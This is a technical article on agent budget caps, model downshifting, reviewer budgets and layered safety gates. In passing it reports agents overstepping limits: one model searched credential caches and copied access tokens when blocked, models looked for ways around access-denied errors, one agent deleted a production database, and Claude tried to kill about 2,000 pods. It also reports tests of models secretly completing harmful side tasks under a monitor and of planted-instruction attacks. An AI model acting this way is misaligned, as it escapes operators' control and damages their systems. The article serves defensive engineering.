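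SynthOrg's *Budget & Cost Control*, the preview documentation for software that organises agents into departments like those of a company, combines three of the responses. In its example, the company has $150 for the month. The software sends a warning when 70 percent of the budget is spent, on day 16, and starts giving new tasks to cheaper models at 80 percent, on day 18. The cheaper models make the money last longer, but spending still reaches 95 percent on day 25, and the software then refuses all new tasks for the rest of the month.

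Combining caps over different periods can spread spending more evenly. In LiteLLM, a key can have both a $10 daily cap and a $100 monthly cap, so one day of heavy use consumes at most about a tenth of the monthly budget.

A new cap can also take effect sooner than an administrator expects, because LiteLLM counts a team member's earlier spending against it. If a member has already spent $500 and an administrator sets a $100 cap, the member's next request fails, even if it comes from an agent in the middle of a task.

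### LiteLLM, Cloudflare and TokenOps compared

LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes switching an API key's requests to a cheaper model when the key reaches its spending cap on the current one. The administrator sets a cap for each model and lists the models to try next. In one example, requests go to GPT-6.1 Sol until the key has spent $5 on it that day, then to Claude Sonnet 5 until it has spent $2 there, and then to GPT-6 Luna until it has spent $1. After that, the caller gets an error. Caps for individual models require LiteLLM's paid licence.

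LiteLLM treats any fallback without a cap of its own as unlimited. If the administrator forgot to cap Luna in that example, spending would no longer be limited to $8 a day. An agent stuck in a loop that cost $5 an hour would still cost $2.50 an hour on a model at half the price, or $30 over a 12-hour night. The fallback also doesn't have to be cheaper. The manual's first example switches from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, to GPT-6.1 Sol.

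Cloudflare's gateway blocks requests once spending reaches the limit, unless the administrator has set up a route with a fallback. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* gives the example of switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Kimi K2.6, an open model that Cloudflare can run itself.

TokenOps is a thin layer of code around the model and the agent's tools that keeps one budget for the whole run. At about 80 percent of that budget, it moves the agent to a cheaper model and adds an instruction to answer from the information it already has. Before each later call, it calculates the most the call could cost, and shortens the permitted output or stops the run if the remaining budget would not cover it. After a stop, it refuses further calls until an operator resumes the run.

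| | LiteLLM | Cloudflare | TokenOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the switch | One key's spending on one model | Spending under a rule for the main model | About 80% of a run's budget |
| Result if nobody sets up a fallback | Error | Block until the budget resets | Stop at the cap |
| Notice of the switch | None to the caller, but the spending log names the new model | None described | An instruction to the agent and an entry in the run's log |

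TokenOps gives the agent the most advance notice, but its instruction suits some tasks better than others. A research agent that has searched 20 websites can reasonably answer from what it has found. An agent repairing a database might take the same instruction as a reason to skip its last checks.

### Twenty calls at once

A cap can fail when an agent makes several calls at the same time. Suppose a team has a cap of $50, the gateway has recorded $49.90, and 20 sub-agents each send a call that could cost up to $0.60. If the gateway compares the cap only with recorded spending, it lets all 20 calls through, because none of them has a recorded cost yet. Spending can then reach

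$$49.90 + 20 \times 0.60 = 61.90$$

dollars, almost a quarter over the cap. Cloudflare acknowledges that a burst of requests can briefly exceed its limits for this reason.

LiteLLM avoids the problem by reserving money before each call, which it does by default:

1. It estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the request and the longest answer the settings allow.
2. It sets that amount aside from the budget.
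3. It refuses the call if the budget can't cover the amount.
4. When the answer arrives, it replaces the reserved amount with the real cost.

With 10 cents left, LiteLLM would refuse all 20 calls, and spending would stay at $49.90.

The drawback is that most calls cost much less than their maximum. If $6 remains, LiteLLM can admit only ten of the 20 calls at first, even though all 20 would cost $1 at the real cost of 5 cents each. Lowering the limit on answer length brings the estimate closer to the real cost, but may cut off long answers.

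A gateway without reservation needs a margin instead. If at most $n$ calls run at once and each costs at most $m$, a total limit of $C$ holds as long as the gateway stops admitting calls at

$$T = C - n \times m$$

With the figures above, $T$ is $38, so the gateway has to stop at 76 percent of the limit. TokenOps can keep the gap between $T$ and the limit small by capping the number of simultaneous calls.

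LiteLLM's reservation also can't price a batch job, because the request contains only a reference to the file with the prompts. LiteLLM describes the switch to a fallback model as depending on the spending a key has accumulated on a model, but doesn't specify whether that includes reservations. An operator who relies on the switch should send a burst of test calls and measure how far spending overshoots the cap.

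A cap also needs a reliable record of spending. If LiteLLM runs without a database, it can't enforce a gateway-wide cap, so it logs one warning at startup and then lets every request through. A stale counter can also let a key exceed its budget after a restart. An optional setting makes LiteLLM reject requests when it can't verify spending.

Microsoft found a related bug in its own system. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs under one $2 budget, but each program kept its own count from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by having both agents use one shared record. By default, though, TokenOps reads a local copy of that record and updates the shared one after each call, because a strict check adds a network round trip to every call.

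### Switching in the middle of a task

LiteLLM checks the budget at each call, so a cheaper model can take over partway through a task. SynthOrg switches to a cheaper model only when it assigns a new task, so an agent that starts a task on a large model finishes it on that model even if spending passes the threshold. This keeps one model responsible for the whole task, but a runaway task can continue at the full price, so SynthOrg also needs its per-task cost limit.

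Anthropic's *Model configuration*, in a version from the time of Opus 4.8, describes a mode that deliberately switches models mid-task, with Opus writing the plan and the cheaper Sonnet carrying it out. According to the same documentation, Claude Code may also fall back from Opus to Sonnet when a user reaches a usage threshold. That fallback can happen at any point in the work.

#### Paying again for stored context

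Switching models mid-task can cost more than it saves, because one model can't use context cached by another. The new model has to process the entire conversation again, even if the text is identical, according to Anthropic's guide to prompt caching for Claude Code.

Suppose an agent on Opus 5.5 has a stored conversation of 200,000 tokens, which would cost 4 cents to read on the next call. If the agent switches to Sonnet 5.5, the same text costs 40 cents as ordinary input, at $2 per million tokens, or 50 cents at the $2.50 rate Anthropic charges to store it for later calls. Each later call then reads the context for 2 cents instead of 4, so the switch recovers its extra 46 cents after 23 more calls. If storing cost nothing extra, it would take 18.

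The next table repeats this calculation for three switches at Anthropic's current prices. It covers only the 200,000 tokens of context and assumes that both models split the text into the same number of tokens.

| Switch | Next call without a switch | First call after the switch | Saving on each later call | Later calls to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 | $0.04 | $1.00 | None | Never |
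| Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 | $0.04 | $0.50 | $0.02 | 23 |
| Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 | $0.04 | $0.125 | $0.03 | 3 |

Stored context costs the same on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so that switch can pay off only through cheaper output and new input. The agent would have to write 48,000 tokens to recover the 96 cents from output alone. In the second case, if each call produces 1,000 tokens, cheaper output means the switch to Sonnet pays off after 15 later calls instead of 23.

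Low prices for reading stored context make switching less attractive. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the ordinary input price for this on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a tenth on most of its other models. At a tenth, with no extra charge for storage, switching from Opus to Sonnet would pay off after eight later calls. It would take more calls at a twentieth.

Switching at 80 percent of a run's budget may leave too few calls for the savings to cover the cost of the switch. If a daily budget resets at midnight and the agent returns to Opus, Opus normally has to process the conversation again because its stored copy has expired. That costs another dollar for 200,000 tokens.

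Claude Code asks users to confirm a manual model switch while the stored context is still available. A gateway that changes the model behind the harness bypasses this confirmation, so its administrator has to work out in advance whether a switch is worthwhile.

#### Cheaper ways to save in mid-task

The harness can shorten the conversation before it switches. Opus can read its stored context for 4 cents and write a 5,000-token summary for 10 cents. Starting Sonnet with 20,000 tokens, including its instructions and the summary, costs another 5 cents. The total is 19 cents instead of 50, and every later call is also cheaper. But the summary may leave out a user's ban on an action, as can happen under auto mode.

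Another option is to keep the model and lower its effort level, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. On Anthropic's newest models, users with an API key or a Claude subscription can change the level without losing the stored context. Microsoft cites a study in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as a plain model on a trivial question, with no gain in accuracy. Lower effort can still worsen results on a hard problem, but it avoids the cost of reprocessing the context and doesn't switch models in the middle of a plan.

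### The cost of a finished task

A cheaper model saves little if it often fails. Let $c$ be the model's cost for one attempt, $v$ the cost of checking the result and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the check catches every failure, it takes an average of $1/p$ attempts to finish the task. The average cost is therefore

$$\frac{c + v}{p}$$

The next table compares two invented models. The $3 check could be a few minutes of an engineer's time, and the free check could be an automated test.

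| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Per finished task, $3 check | Per finished task, free check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | $4 | 90% | $7.78 | $4.44 |
| Cheap | $1 | 50% | $8.00 | $2.00 |

If checking is free, the cheap model costs less than half as much as the expensive one. If each check costs $3, the cheap model costs slightly more, because someone has to check two attempts, on average, for each finished task. The two models cost the same when a check costs $2.75.

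A company may not notice when switching to a cheaper model raises its total cost, because the engineer's time doesn't appear in the model budget. With the $3 check, the switch cuts the model bill from $4.44 to $2.00 per finished task but raises the cost of checking from $3.33 to $6.00. Total spending rises by 22 cents per task, even though the gateway shows a saving of more than half.

If nobody checks the work, the company pays $1 per task and half of the results are wrong. A failed attempt can also do damage that must be repaired. Even if checks are free, the cheap model stops saving money when repairs cost more than $2.75 per failure.

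Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much retrying helps the cheap model. If a task is beyond a model's ability, retries will probably fail too. A model that always succeeds at half of a company's tasks and never at the other half has a 50 percent success rate, but retrying won't finish the second half.

### Routing by difficulty

Researchers worked on choosing between cheap and expensive models well before agents had budget caps. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2024, tries cheaper models first and sends a request to a stronger one if the answer isn't good enough. RouteLLM, from 2025, predicts how difficult a request is and picks the model before any answer is generated.

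In the invented example, trying the cheap model once and then using the expensive one for whatever fails would cost

$$1 + 0.5 \times 4.44 = 3.22$$

dollars per task with free checks, compared with $4.44 for the expensive model alone. With a $3 check, the same approach costs $7.89, slightly more than the $7.78 for using the expensive model from the start. The true costs would be somewhat higher, because the tasks that the cheap model fails are probably the harder ones.

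A budget cap switches models based on how much the agent has spent, regardless of how hard the task is. A run that has used 80 percent of its budget is more likely than average to involve a hard task, so switching at that point can give the cheaper model the work it is least likely to finish. A safer way for a company to save money is to send easy tasks to a cheap model from the beginning and keep the cap for runs that go wrong.

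Microsoft similarly says that routing lowers the expected bill but doesn't limit the worst case. It tested TokenOps in 27 trials with two agent frameworks, Browser Use and MetaGPT, and compared the results with 27 trials without any controls. The average cost of a run fell 79 percent, from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26.

These figures provide little evidence about downshifting on its own, because TokenOps has ten rules, which also shorten prompts, break up loops and stop runs, and Microsoft doesn't separate their effects. The measure of success also favors cost controls, since it counts an uncontrolled run as a failure if it completes its task but exceeds the cap. Microsoft concedes that TokenOps can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and it hasn't yet measured how often the system stops a run that it should have let continue.

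### Downshift or stop

Both Microsoft and Cloudflare prefer to keep an agent working. Microsoft calls stopping a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run can cause the outage the operator wants to avoid. Cloudflare presents its fallback as a way to keep a hard cap from interrupting engineers' work.

Stopping an agent is most dangerous in the middle of a change. Suppose the booking company has approved a migration that renames a column in its production database. The agent renames the column and then has to update the program that reads it. If the cap blocks the agent's next model call, the program keeps querying a column that no longer exists, and customers can't book. A transaction can undo unfinished steps inside the database, but it doesn't cover the program's code.

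The agent can't recover from a budget stop, because it needs a model call to do anything. The harness may also fail to identify the cause. Cloudflare's gateway responds with error 429, "Too Many Requests", which many programs treat as a signal to wait a moment and try again. If the budget is monthly, they could keep retrying for weeks. Docker's tests of agents make the cause clearer by recording a budget stop separately from an error, with the name of the limit and the amount spent.

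The operator can prevent a half-finished migration by reserving money for the whole change, as LiteLLM does for a single call. If the migration needs up to 12 model calls at $0.60 each, the harness reserves $7.20 before the agent renames anything, so no other run can use that money. If less is available, the agent doesn't start. A migration can still take more calls than planned, so the company should also have a tested script that reverses the change without a model.

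Switching to a cheaper model keeps the agent going, but that model then has to finish a plan it didn't make. People who don't know about the switch won't check its work more carefully. tianpan.co's *The Token Budget That Ran Out Mid-Conversation* argues that they conclude the product has become worse. The post relies on anecdotes, but LiteLLM's design makes this plausible, because the caller sees the same model name in its own settings and gets no error.

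A simple remedy is for the harness to name the new model when the switch happens and again in the agent's final report, along with the reason and the time when the budget resets. For important work, it can ask the user to choose between the cheaper model and a larger budget. The same post suggests testing a product in its reduced form as well as its full one. For an agent, that means running the company's own tasks on the fallback model before enabling the switch, which also gives a measured value for $p$.

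Switching to a cheaper model or stopping the agent doesn't undo what the agent has already done. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* points out that a gateway checks the budget when the agent calls its model, not when it uses a tool. One expensive response may contain three tool calls, such as booking a flight, sending a confirmation and closing a support ticket, and the harness runs all three before the next budget check. The post gives no data on how often this happens, but the order of events follows from when the gateway checks the budget.

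Token use is also a poor guide to harm. An agent can use 50,000 tokens thinking about a question without changing anything, or delete a customer's record with a 100-token call. The post therefore proposes a separate allowance for irreversible actions, similar to the limit on deletions that Malhotra's neighbouring team adopted. An agent that has used 99 percent of its token budget could still run a harmless search, while one that has used 80 percent might have to stop before sending another email to a customer.

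The best response depends on why the money ran out and what the agent is doing. An agent that keeps repeating the same failed search should stop, because switching to a cheaper model would only reduce the cost of the loop. TokenOps first adds a correction to the conversation, then stops the run if the repetition continues. An agent working through a queue of routine tasks with automated tests can switch to a cheaper model between tasks, when there is no large context to process again and a failed attempt costs little. An agent that is changing a production system should continue on its original model, using money the operator reserved beforehand, until the next point where the database and the program match, and then stop.

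## Running the gates together when the model changes

When a budget trigger switches an agent to a cheaper model, that model takes over the agent's permissions, plan and unfinished work. The risk depends on whether the cheaper model behaves worse and whether the other gates still work after the switch.

### Are cheaper models more dangerous?

Besides Sol, the GPT-5.6 family includes Terra, a cheaper model, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The table combines results from OpenAI's system card for these models with later results from its card for GPT-6 Astra.

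| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids overwriting a user's data while coding (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoids it and also completes the task (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Resists planted instructions in search results and tool output (higher is better) | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Destructive actions in office tasks, no confirmation policy | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
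| All misaligned outcomes in office tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| All misaligned outcomes in office tasks, with the policy | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

The smaller models did worse than Sol on the coding test but not on the office tasks. On the office tasks, Terra had the fewest misaligned outcomes, and Sol took slightly more destructive actions than either smaller model. With the confirmation policy, none of the three took any destructive actions. They also scored within two points of each other on the confirmation tests described earlier. Switching from Sol to Terra may therefore make a company's agent worse at coding without making it more dangerous on office tasks.

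Claude models show a similar mix. Anthropic (2026) reports that an attacker who plants instructions succeeds within 15 attempts 1.0 percent of the time against Opus 5.5, 7.1 percent against the much smaller Haiku 5.5, and 83.2 percent against the older Haiku 4.5. Success also varied by type of work. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2 percent of coding cases but 24.4 percent of cases in which it operated a computer through the screen.

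Yet Haiku 4.5 did well on other measures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reported a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour for it than for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. But Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported that the larger Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Opus 5 also did better than Mythos 5, which is stronger at exploiting software flaws.

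A weaker model may also be less able to hide harmful actions. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while a monitor watched. On one test, when the monitor couldn't read the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

The age of the fallback model can matter more than its size. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but Crane's agent deleted a production database after meeting a similar obstacle. Operators should update their list of fallback models whenever a safer cheap model comes out.

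Anthropic's summaries for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 give no rates for accidental deletions or missed confirmations, and the Sonnet summary also gives none for planted instructions. An operator who needs those figures has to look in the full system cards or test the models.

### Four rules for a downshift

**Keeping the permissions** is the default if nobody sets a rule. A fixed gate blocks a forbidden command from any model, and the scores above don't show that a cheaper model is always worse. Keeping permissions also avoids interrupting a migration halfway. But people often grant permissions after watching a particular model work. If an engineer lets Opus run clean-up scripts without review because it has always used them sensibly, Haiku inherits that exemption without the same track record.

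The booking company could narrow the agent's permissions by cutting the cap on deleted staging tables from 20 to five and requiring confirmation for any change to a shared system. Most routine work would continue, and a mistake would do less damage. But the company would have to maintain a second set of rules, and an agent blocked by a new rule may look for a way around it. When a job at OpenAI couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden credential caches and copied the access tokens it found to another machine. The operator therefore needs to replace the agent's credential with a weaker one, because the old one would still work after the harness rules were tightened.

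**Suspending destructive actions** is simple to enforce, and most deletions can wait. But reversing a failed migration may require dropping a new table, which the suspension would block. The suspension also lasts as long as the cheaper models are in use. In SynthOrg's example, they take over on day 18 and the software refuses new tasks from day 25. A team that normally deletes 200 test databases a day would have 1,400 left over by then, so disposable test data needs an exemption.

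**Requiring fresh approval** means a person learns about the switch and can decide whether the new model should continue. Nelson's receipts can enforce this because they can record the model. But the approval requests may arrive together. If 20 agents share a team budget and each has three standing permissions, crossing the threshold produces 60 requests. At 16.3 seconds each, they take about 16 minutes to answer, and the approver may well stop reading them.

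A sensible default is to let a signed approval for one exact deletion stay valid when the model changes, because the new model can't change what the approval covers. Standing permissions to delete lasting data should lapse at the change until someone renews them, while the usual rules still apply to disposable test data. The operator can relax this default once tests show that the fallback model handles the work safely.

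### The Autonomy Governor draft

Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes one procedure for choosing a model and deciding how much human oversight an action needs. The draft's file name calls it an "autonomy governor". Before an action runs, the system estimates its risk, works out how much assurance it needs, checks whether the action meets that requirement and records the decision. Each of three kinds of action has its own scale:

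- Authenticating a person ranges from one light check to several strong ones.
- Running a task ranges from acting alone, through drafting an action for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorisation.
- Choosing a computing resource, such as a model, ranges from using one to having several cross-check each other.

The draft doesn't link the scales, so switching to a weaker model doesn't automatically increase oversight. The scale for models measures how many of them check an answer, regardless of their ability, so Opus alone and Haiku alone would be at the same level. The draft doesn't mention budgets either, so an operator would have to add a rule, such as raising oversight by one level after a switch to a cheaper model.

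Zagarella also describes a way to adjust oversight over time. A failed check immediately raises the oversight requirement by one level. The requirement falls again only after the pass rate has stayed above a threshold for several rounds, because missing a failure is usually worse than doing some extra checks. Results are recorded by type of action, so an expensive model's good results could reduce oversight of its cheaper replacement. Starting a new record at each downshift would prevent this.

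Two rules in the design conflict. One requires more oversight after a single failure. The other requires more only when the pass rate falls below a lower threshold, and counts a pass rate above an upper threshold towards less oversight. If the thresholds are 90 and 95 percent and one check in 100 fails, the pass rate is 99 percent, so the first rule requires more oversight while the second counts the result towards less.

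The document is an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing. Zagarella, its only author, offers it to a proposed working group on audit records at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It expires on 25 February 2027.

### A separate budget for the reviewer

If the agent and its automated reviewer share a budget, one cap can switch both to cheaper models at the same time. Suppose the original agent proposes 10 dangerous actions in a month and the reviewer misses 17 percent of them, so 1.7 get through on average. The next table uses invented figures for the cheaper models, with the agent proposing 15 dangerous actions and the reviewer missing 34 percent.

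| | Original reviewer | Cheaper reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Cheaper agent | 2.6 | 5.1 |

If a cap stops the reviewer altogether, a harness that fails closed will block the agent's actions, and the agent may spend its remaining money retrying them. A harness that fails open will let the agent work without review.

The reviewer therefore needs its own budget and no automatic switch to a cheaper model. In a gateway such as LiteLLM, giving the reviewer a separate key isn't enough if that key belongs to the same user or team as the agent's, because a shared cap may cover both. The reviewer's budget still needs a limit, since an agent stuck in a loop can keep triggering reviews. Reaching that limit should pause the agent and alert someone.

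Suppose the agent has $B$ dollars left, each of its model calls costs $c$ and leads to $k$ reviews, and each review costs $r$. The reviewer needs

$$\frac{B}{c} \times k \times r$$

Suppose an agent has $3 left to spend on calls at 5 cents each, and reviewing each call costs another 1 cent. The agent can make 60 calls, which cost 60 cents to review. If it moves to a model at half the price, it can make 120 calls, and reviewing them all costs $1.20. Switching to the cheaper model therefore raises the total cost of review when the operator is trying to save money.

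Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for auto mode's reviewer, which removes part of this conflict. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power. An operator whose agent switches from Astra to another model should check whether this monitoring still applies.

A reviewer may perform differently after the agent switches models, even if the reviewer's own model stays the same. Some monitors read the agent's reasoning, and models vary in how much their reasoning reveals. OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which made them easier to detect. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. If an agent switches from Opus to Sonnet 5, which is also the default for Claude Code's separate review requests, the same model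 may both propose and review an action. The reviewer has different instructions and sees less of the conversation, but it could still miss the same problems as the agent.

### The order of the checks

| Check | Why it comes at this point | If it is down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity of the agent and its current model | The right permissions depend on both | Refuse all changes |
| 2. Target lookup and dry run | The rules need the real target and the number of items | Treat the target as production |
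| 3. Fixed rules and deletion cap | They cost little, and no text can persuade them | Refuse all changes |
| 4. Automated reviewer | It can remove bad requests before they take up a person's time | Ask a person, or refuse if nobody is available |
| 5. Person's confirmation or signature | People have the least time to spare | Refuse when the time limit passes |
| 6. The service's check of the approval and the target's current state | Either may have changed while the person was deciding | Refuse |
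| 7. Delayed deletion | It gives people time to notice a mistake | Refuse permanent deletion |

GitLab goes further at the third step and gives the agent no tools if the rule lookup fails. Budget checks don't appear in the table because they happen before the model proposes an action.

Running the cheap checks first saves a lot of money. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and the early checks settle 900 of them. Reviewing the other 100 at 1 cent each costs $1. If five of those then need a person, at 45 cents each, the total is $3.25. Asking a person about all 1,000 would cost $450.

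Several gates can catch the same mistake. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes in about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It also queued deletions that would have disrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands. A cap of 20 deletions could have blocked the bulk deletion without relying on a model's judgment.

The approval page should probably leave out the reviewer's verdict. An operator who sees that an automated check passed the action may look at it less carefully, which would make the two checks less independent.

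### Failing closed or open

When a gate is down, the operator has to compare the cost of waiting, $D$, with the expected harm from acting unchecked. If $q$ is the chance that the action is harmful and $L$ is the loss, failing open is cheaper only when

$$D > q \times L$$

Waiting until morning to delete an old production volume costs less than a dollar. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200,000 loss, deleting it unchecked has an expected cost of $20, so the gate should fail closed.

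Suppose the booking service has crashed and the company is losing $2,000 an hour. An agent could restart the service, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5,000 of damage. The expected harm is $5, so waiting an hour for a check costs 400 times as much as restarting without one.

These estimates can be too optimistic during an outage. An attacker might disable the reviewer to get an action through, and an agent is more likely to misread a failing system. A company can list a few safe repairs in advance, such as restarting a service, adding storage or cutting off public access. A small local program can allow those repairs while the main gate is down and refuse everything else.

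### One request through every gate

Suppose the booking company gives an agent $20 to repair its import tests in staging. The cap switches the agent from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 at 80 percent of that budget. One call takes spending to $16.40, or 82 percent, so the next call goes to Sonnet.

Staging is short of space. Earlier in the conversation, Opus described `vol-31` as an unused staging volume, so Sonnet proposes to delete it. But an engineer attached the volume to the production database yesterday and forgot to change its label.

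1. Switch: at 14:02 the gateway records the new model and tells the harness. The reviewer has a separate budget and keeps its model.
2. Identity: the proxy identifies the agent as running on Sonnet 5.5. Its standing permission to delete staging volumes has lapsed, so this deletion needs a signed approval.
3. Lookup: the company's records label the volume as staging, but the cloud host shows that something wrote to it at 14:03. A careful gate would treat this conflict as a sign of production data and refuse. Suppose this one reads only the label.
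4. Rules: the ban on deleting production volumes doesn't apply to a volume labelled as staging, and one deletion is within the cap.
5. Reviewer: the user asked for repaired tests and never named the volume, and the agent didn't create it. The reviewer should block the deletion, but suppose it misses this.
6. Approval: the operations lead's phone shows the staging label, the recent write and the switch to Sonnet. The lead notices only the label and signs. The approval requires the volume to be detached.
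7. Service: the cloud host finds that `vol-31` is attached to a running database. It refuses the deletion and reports why.

If the host didn't check the volume's state, it would take the volume out of use and bookings would stop. With a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion, an engineer could still restore the volume.

Using the earlier test results, the chance that both the reviewer and the person miss such a deletion is about

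$$0.17 \times 0.864 \approx 0.15$$

The risk rises to about 61 percent with the 70.3 percent miss rate that Ji and colleagues found for actions the reviewer saw. These rates come from different tests, and multiplying them assumes that the mistakes are independent. The wrong label could mislead both the reviewer and the lead, so the real risk may be higher. The host's check is more reliable here because it uses the volume's current state instead of the label.

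### Testing the whole system

The company should run its tests in a copy of the system, with invented data and no credentials that work in production. Testers can send dangerous tool calls directly to the gates, since waiting for an agent to make one would take too long. Astra took no destructive actions in OpenAI's office tests, so testers would learn little about a deletion gate from a similar run. After testing the gates directly, they can run complete tasks with the agent to check that everything works together.

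| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous action | Requests deletion of a live volume with a staging label | The gate refuses and the volume remains |
| Harmless traffic | Replays a week of ordinary requests | Nearly all run, and someone examines each block |
| Gate outage | Turns off each gate in turn, then makes it slow or return nonsense | The system follows the table of failure rules |
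| Expired approval | Sends an approval one minute late, then uses a valid one twice | The service refuses the late one and the second use |
| Forced downshift | Lowers the cap so the switch comes just before a deletion | The new rules apply and the reviewer keeps its model |

The same test should include both harmless and dangerous requests, because otherwise a gate could score perfectly by blocking everything. OpenAI tested its dots with a similar mix. Each of 100 runs contained 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks, and no attack succeeded.

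Recorded sessions can make the downshift test more realistic. OpenAI replayed sessions from its own staff, and a company could do the same with its sessions, starting where the cap would cause a switch. The new model may make different tool calls, so the recorded results won't always fit. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools. When a judge tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated session 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A company with a working copy of its system can run the calls there instead of simulating them.

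#### What to log

For every proposed action, including blocked ones, the log should contain:

- the user's task, the agent's identity and the exact tool call
- the model the operator requested, the model that answered and the reason for any switch
- the spending at that moment and the permissions in force
- the target, its current state and the dry run's result
- each gate's decision, reason, version and response time
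- the approval, the final result and any later recovery

The agent must not be able to change this log, and the system should remove passwords and tokens before storing it. The log should record which model answered, because a gateway may switch models without notifying the caller. Testers should also check the database or volume itself, since a tool can return a refusal after it has deleted something.

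#### How many trials are enough

The earlier limit of about $3/n$ for a clean test comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of seeing no misses at a true miss rate of $p$, to 5 percent. For 300 trials, the limits are:

| Misses in 300 trials | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A claim that a gate misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions needs about 3,000 trials without a miss.

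Repeating the same case adds less information than testing new ones. In the Trajectory Labs study that Anthropic commissioned, auto mode's clean record comes from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.4 percent if all 720 runs were independent, and about 4 percent if the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result. The real limit is probably between the two.

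Comparing two models takes even more trials. Reliably distinguishing a destructive-action rate of 2.4 percent from one of 2.9 percent takes roughly 16,000 trials per model. Most companies can detect only a large change after a switch to a cheaper model, so similar results in a small test don't prove the cheaper model is equally safe.

Fixed checks need fewer repetitions because a correct signature check should reject an expired approval every time. Testers learn more from trying different errors than from sending the same one 300 times. When the company changes its fallback model, it should repeat the agent and reviewer trials, but it can keep the signature results if the signature-checking code hasn't changed.
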